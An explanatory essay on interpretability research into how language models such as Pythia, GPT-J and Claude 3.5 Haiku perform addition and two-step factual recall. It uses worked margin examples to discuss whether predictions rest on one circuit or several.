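In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training. At each checkpoint, the rules that lasted until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. The researchers found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism, the way a general solution replaces memorization in grokking. However, they started at the earliest checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier change.

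### Numbers on a helix

Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, appear to add numbers using sine waves, much as small networks do in modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested them and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number *a* by its position along a line and around four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A period of 10 means that numbers ten apart have the same position on the circle. The line and the circles together form a kind of helix, which is a weighted combination of nine functions:

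*a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by giving it a sum with a different first number and replacing its representation of that number with the fitted helix for *a*. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer that is correct for *a* by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full representation of *a*. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and an equally large polynomial by only 3.09.

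GPT-J then seems to add the numbers in stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers convert that helix into logits. On this account, the stages run in sequence, but each one handles several periods in parallel.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the entire helix from the representation of *a*, performance fell about as much as when they removed the whole representation. This shows that addition depends on the helix, but it doesn't show how the periods combine.

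We can use the formula for modular addition to predict the effect of removing a single period. Suppose each period adds a cosine of strength 1 to the logits, and ignore the line. The table shows how much each period then contributes to the margin of the right answer over a wrong one.

| Distance of the wrong answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
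| 2 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The three short periods overlap, since each helps to determine the last digit. Without period 10, periods 2 and 5 would still distinguish all ten last digits. No other circle can replace period 100, because numbers that differ by ten occupy the same point on each of the others. If the real contributions are similar, removing period 10 should look like removing parallel evidence, while removing period 100 should cause errors in the tens digit unless the line prevents them.

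Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these periodic features but think they are only part of a more complicated mechanism. The two accounts are compatible if many of the small rules take the helix as input. One researcher may then describe a single algorithm where another counts many parts, as with the five frequencies in modular addition.

### The size of a sum and its last digit

The same division between rough size and last digit appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for its neurons made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. For each prompt, they traced how the active features influenced each other and the answer.

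Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One combines "near 36" with "near 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

The two paths supply different parts of the answer. Twenty of the possible sums of two numbers below 100 end in 5, so the last-digit path alone can't identify the sum. If the size path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, exactly one of them ends in 5.

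Each path supplies information that the other lacks, so the two are not redundant. If the size path were removed and all 20 sums ending in 5 were equally likely, the loss would be ln 20, or about 3.0. If the last-digit path were removed and ten numbers were equally likely, the loss would be ln 10, or about 2.3. If the paths were redundant, removing either one would leave the loss low.

Both paths support 95 over most other numbers, so both are circuits by the definition used here, and their contributions to each margin can add. But nearly all the evidence against any given wrong answer comes from one path or the other, so the paths are not two independent predictions of the whole answer. The size path supplies the evidence against 85, which has the same last digit as 95, and the last-digit path supplies nearly all the evidence against 94, which is close to 95 in size.

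Interventions support this account. When the model was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 changed its answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for the last digit of 59 changed it to 91. Both wrong answers have the right tens digit. Suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit features active when the model predicted a journal's year of publication in an academic citation. The volume number was 36, and adding it to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", only the last digit of the prediction changed, giving 1998.

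Haiku also combines separate parts when it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The researchers could separately change the operation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer. Each part is needed for a different property of the answer, as with the subject and relation heads.

Small models trained only on arithmetic may use cleaner algorithms. A revised version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts their digit-by-digit approach with Haiku's method.

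### Two steps and a shortcut

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and this is a better candidate for a whole answer reached by two routes. Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route, in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

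The shortcut may come from a memorized association between the two cities. But if it also helps when the same question appears in new text, it counts as a generalizing circuit under the held-out test, just as a memorized irregular verb does.

The experiments mainly test the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour capitals produced answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

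This last result is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is weak. Suppose the two-step route adds 6 to the margin of "Austin" over "Sacramento" and the shortcut adds 3. Removing the Texas features would leave a margin of 3, so the model would still answer "Austin". Replacing them with California features would change the two-step contribution to −6 and the total to −3, so the model would answer "Sacramento" even with the shortcut intact.

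Suppression has a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues set the features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which can make a route look essential even if it supplies only part of the margin. Suppressing "Dallas" is even less informative about the two routes because both start there.

The experiments therefore show the behaviour expected of steps in a chain, while the shortcut's contribution is inferred from the traced connections. To find out how the routes combine, researchers could use the double-ablation test, measuring the margin after blocking the shortcut, after removing the Texas features, and after doing both.

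These cases also aren't a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are.

### One skill or several behind each token

Researchers need to study ordinary text as well as chosen prompts to find out how common multiple circuits are. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not.

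Their theory tries to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. They rank the skills by how often text requires them and assume that the share of tokens requiring skill *k* is

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. They also assume that each token depends on at most one skill. If the loss on a token is *b* before the model learns the relevant skill and *a* afterwards, a model with the *n* most common skills has an average loss of

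a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that require a skill it hasn't learned).

That share falls roughly as n^(−α). Each new skill abruptly lowers the loss on its own tokens, but the average loss falls smoothly because it combines many such drops.

Michaud and colleagues' theory applies the single-circuit view to a whole language model. Each skill helps predict a separate set of tokens, so the skills' reductions in average loss add up. They first tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 parity problems, some much more common than others. As they increased the network's size or its training data, the loss on each problem dropped at a different size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly.

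They then measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of held-out text for seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters (excluding the embeddings that represent tokens). For the first six, the average loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the theory assumes, a tenfold increase in skills would remove only about 17% of the loss that can still be removed. A method that counts circuits by looking for a hundredfold drop in loss for each one would therefore miss nearly all of these skills.

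The average is also a poor measure of what happens on easy tokens, because losses close to zero were by far the most common but contributed little to it. Most of the average came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, so the model gave the actual next token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size to see whether each token depends on one skill. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its loss depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. The loss on a monogenic token should drop sharply at one model size, while the loss on a polygenic token should fall at several sizes as the model acquires more of the relevant skills.

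They found examples of both, with many cases in between. On most tokens, the loss improved at more than one size, which they take as a sign that most tokens are polygenic. If that's right, most predictions have several sources, and the simplifying assumption of one skill per token fails for most ordinary text.

### Why a smooth curve isn't enough

Inferring several skills from a smooth curve assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it. If a single circuit can improve gradually, it can produce the same curve. The figures below are calculated for two classes.

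| Model size | One circuit that gets stronger | Circuits that each add a margin of 2 | Total margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | margin of 2 | one | 2 | 0.127 |
| Second | margin of 4 | two | 4 | 0.018 |
| Third | margin of 6 | three | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Largest | margin of 8 | four | 8 | 0.0003 |

The two explanations give identical losses at every model size, so only ablation would distinguish them. In the largest model, removing the single circuit would raise the loss to 0.69, while removing one of the four circuits would raise it to 0.0025.

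Larger models might also replace a circuit instead of adding another. A small model could predict a word from the word before it, a medium one from the grammar of the sentence, and a large one from the meaning of the paragraph. The loss would then improve at several sizes even if each model used only one circuit. Each size is a separately trained network, so the loss curve doesn't show whether the largest one also contains the smaller models' circuits.

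A sharp drop is ambiguous too. In the invented Colosseum example, the loss is 10.8 with neither mechanism and 0.025 with both. If both appeared between one model size and the next, the curve would have a single large drop and the token would look monogenic. This could easily happen with only seven model sizes and large gaps between some of them.

Michaud and colleagues compared only intact models, so their experiment doesn't show any of the ablation patterns. A follow-up could choose some tokens with sharp loss curves and some with smooth ones, find the circuits that support them in the largest model, and remove those circuits singly and in pairs. Gong and colleagues have already done this for the name-mover heads and their backups, but they knew which heads to remove. For ordinary text, researchers would first need a reliable way to find the circuits. Parameter decomposition might provide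 one, but researchers have so far applied it only to a small language model.
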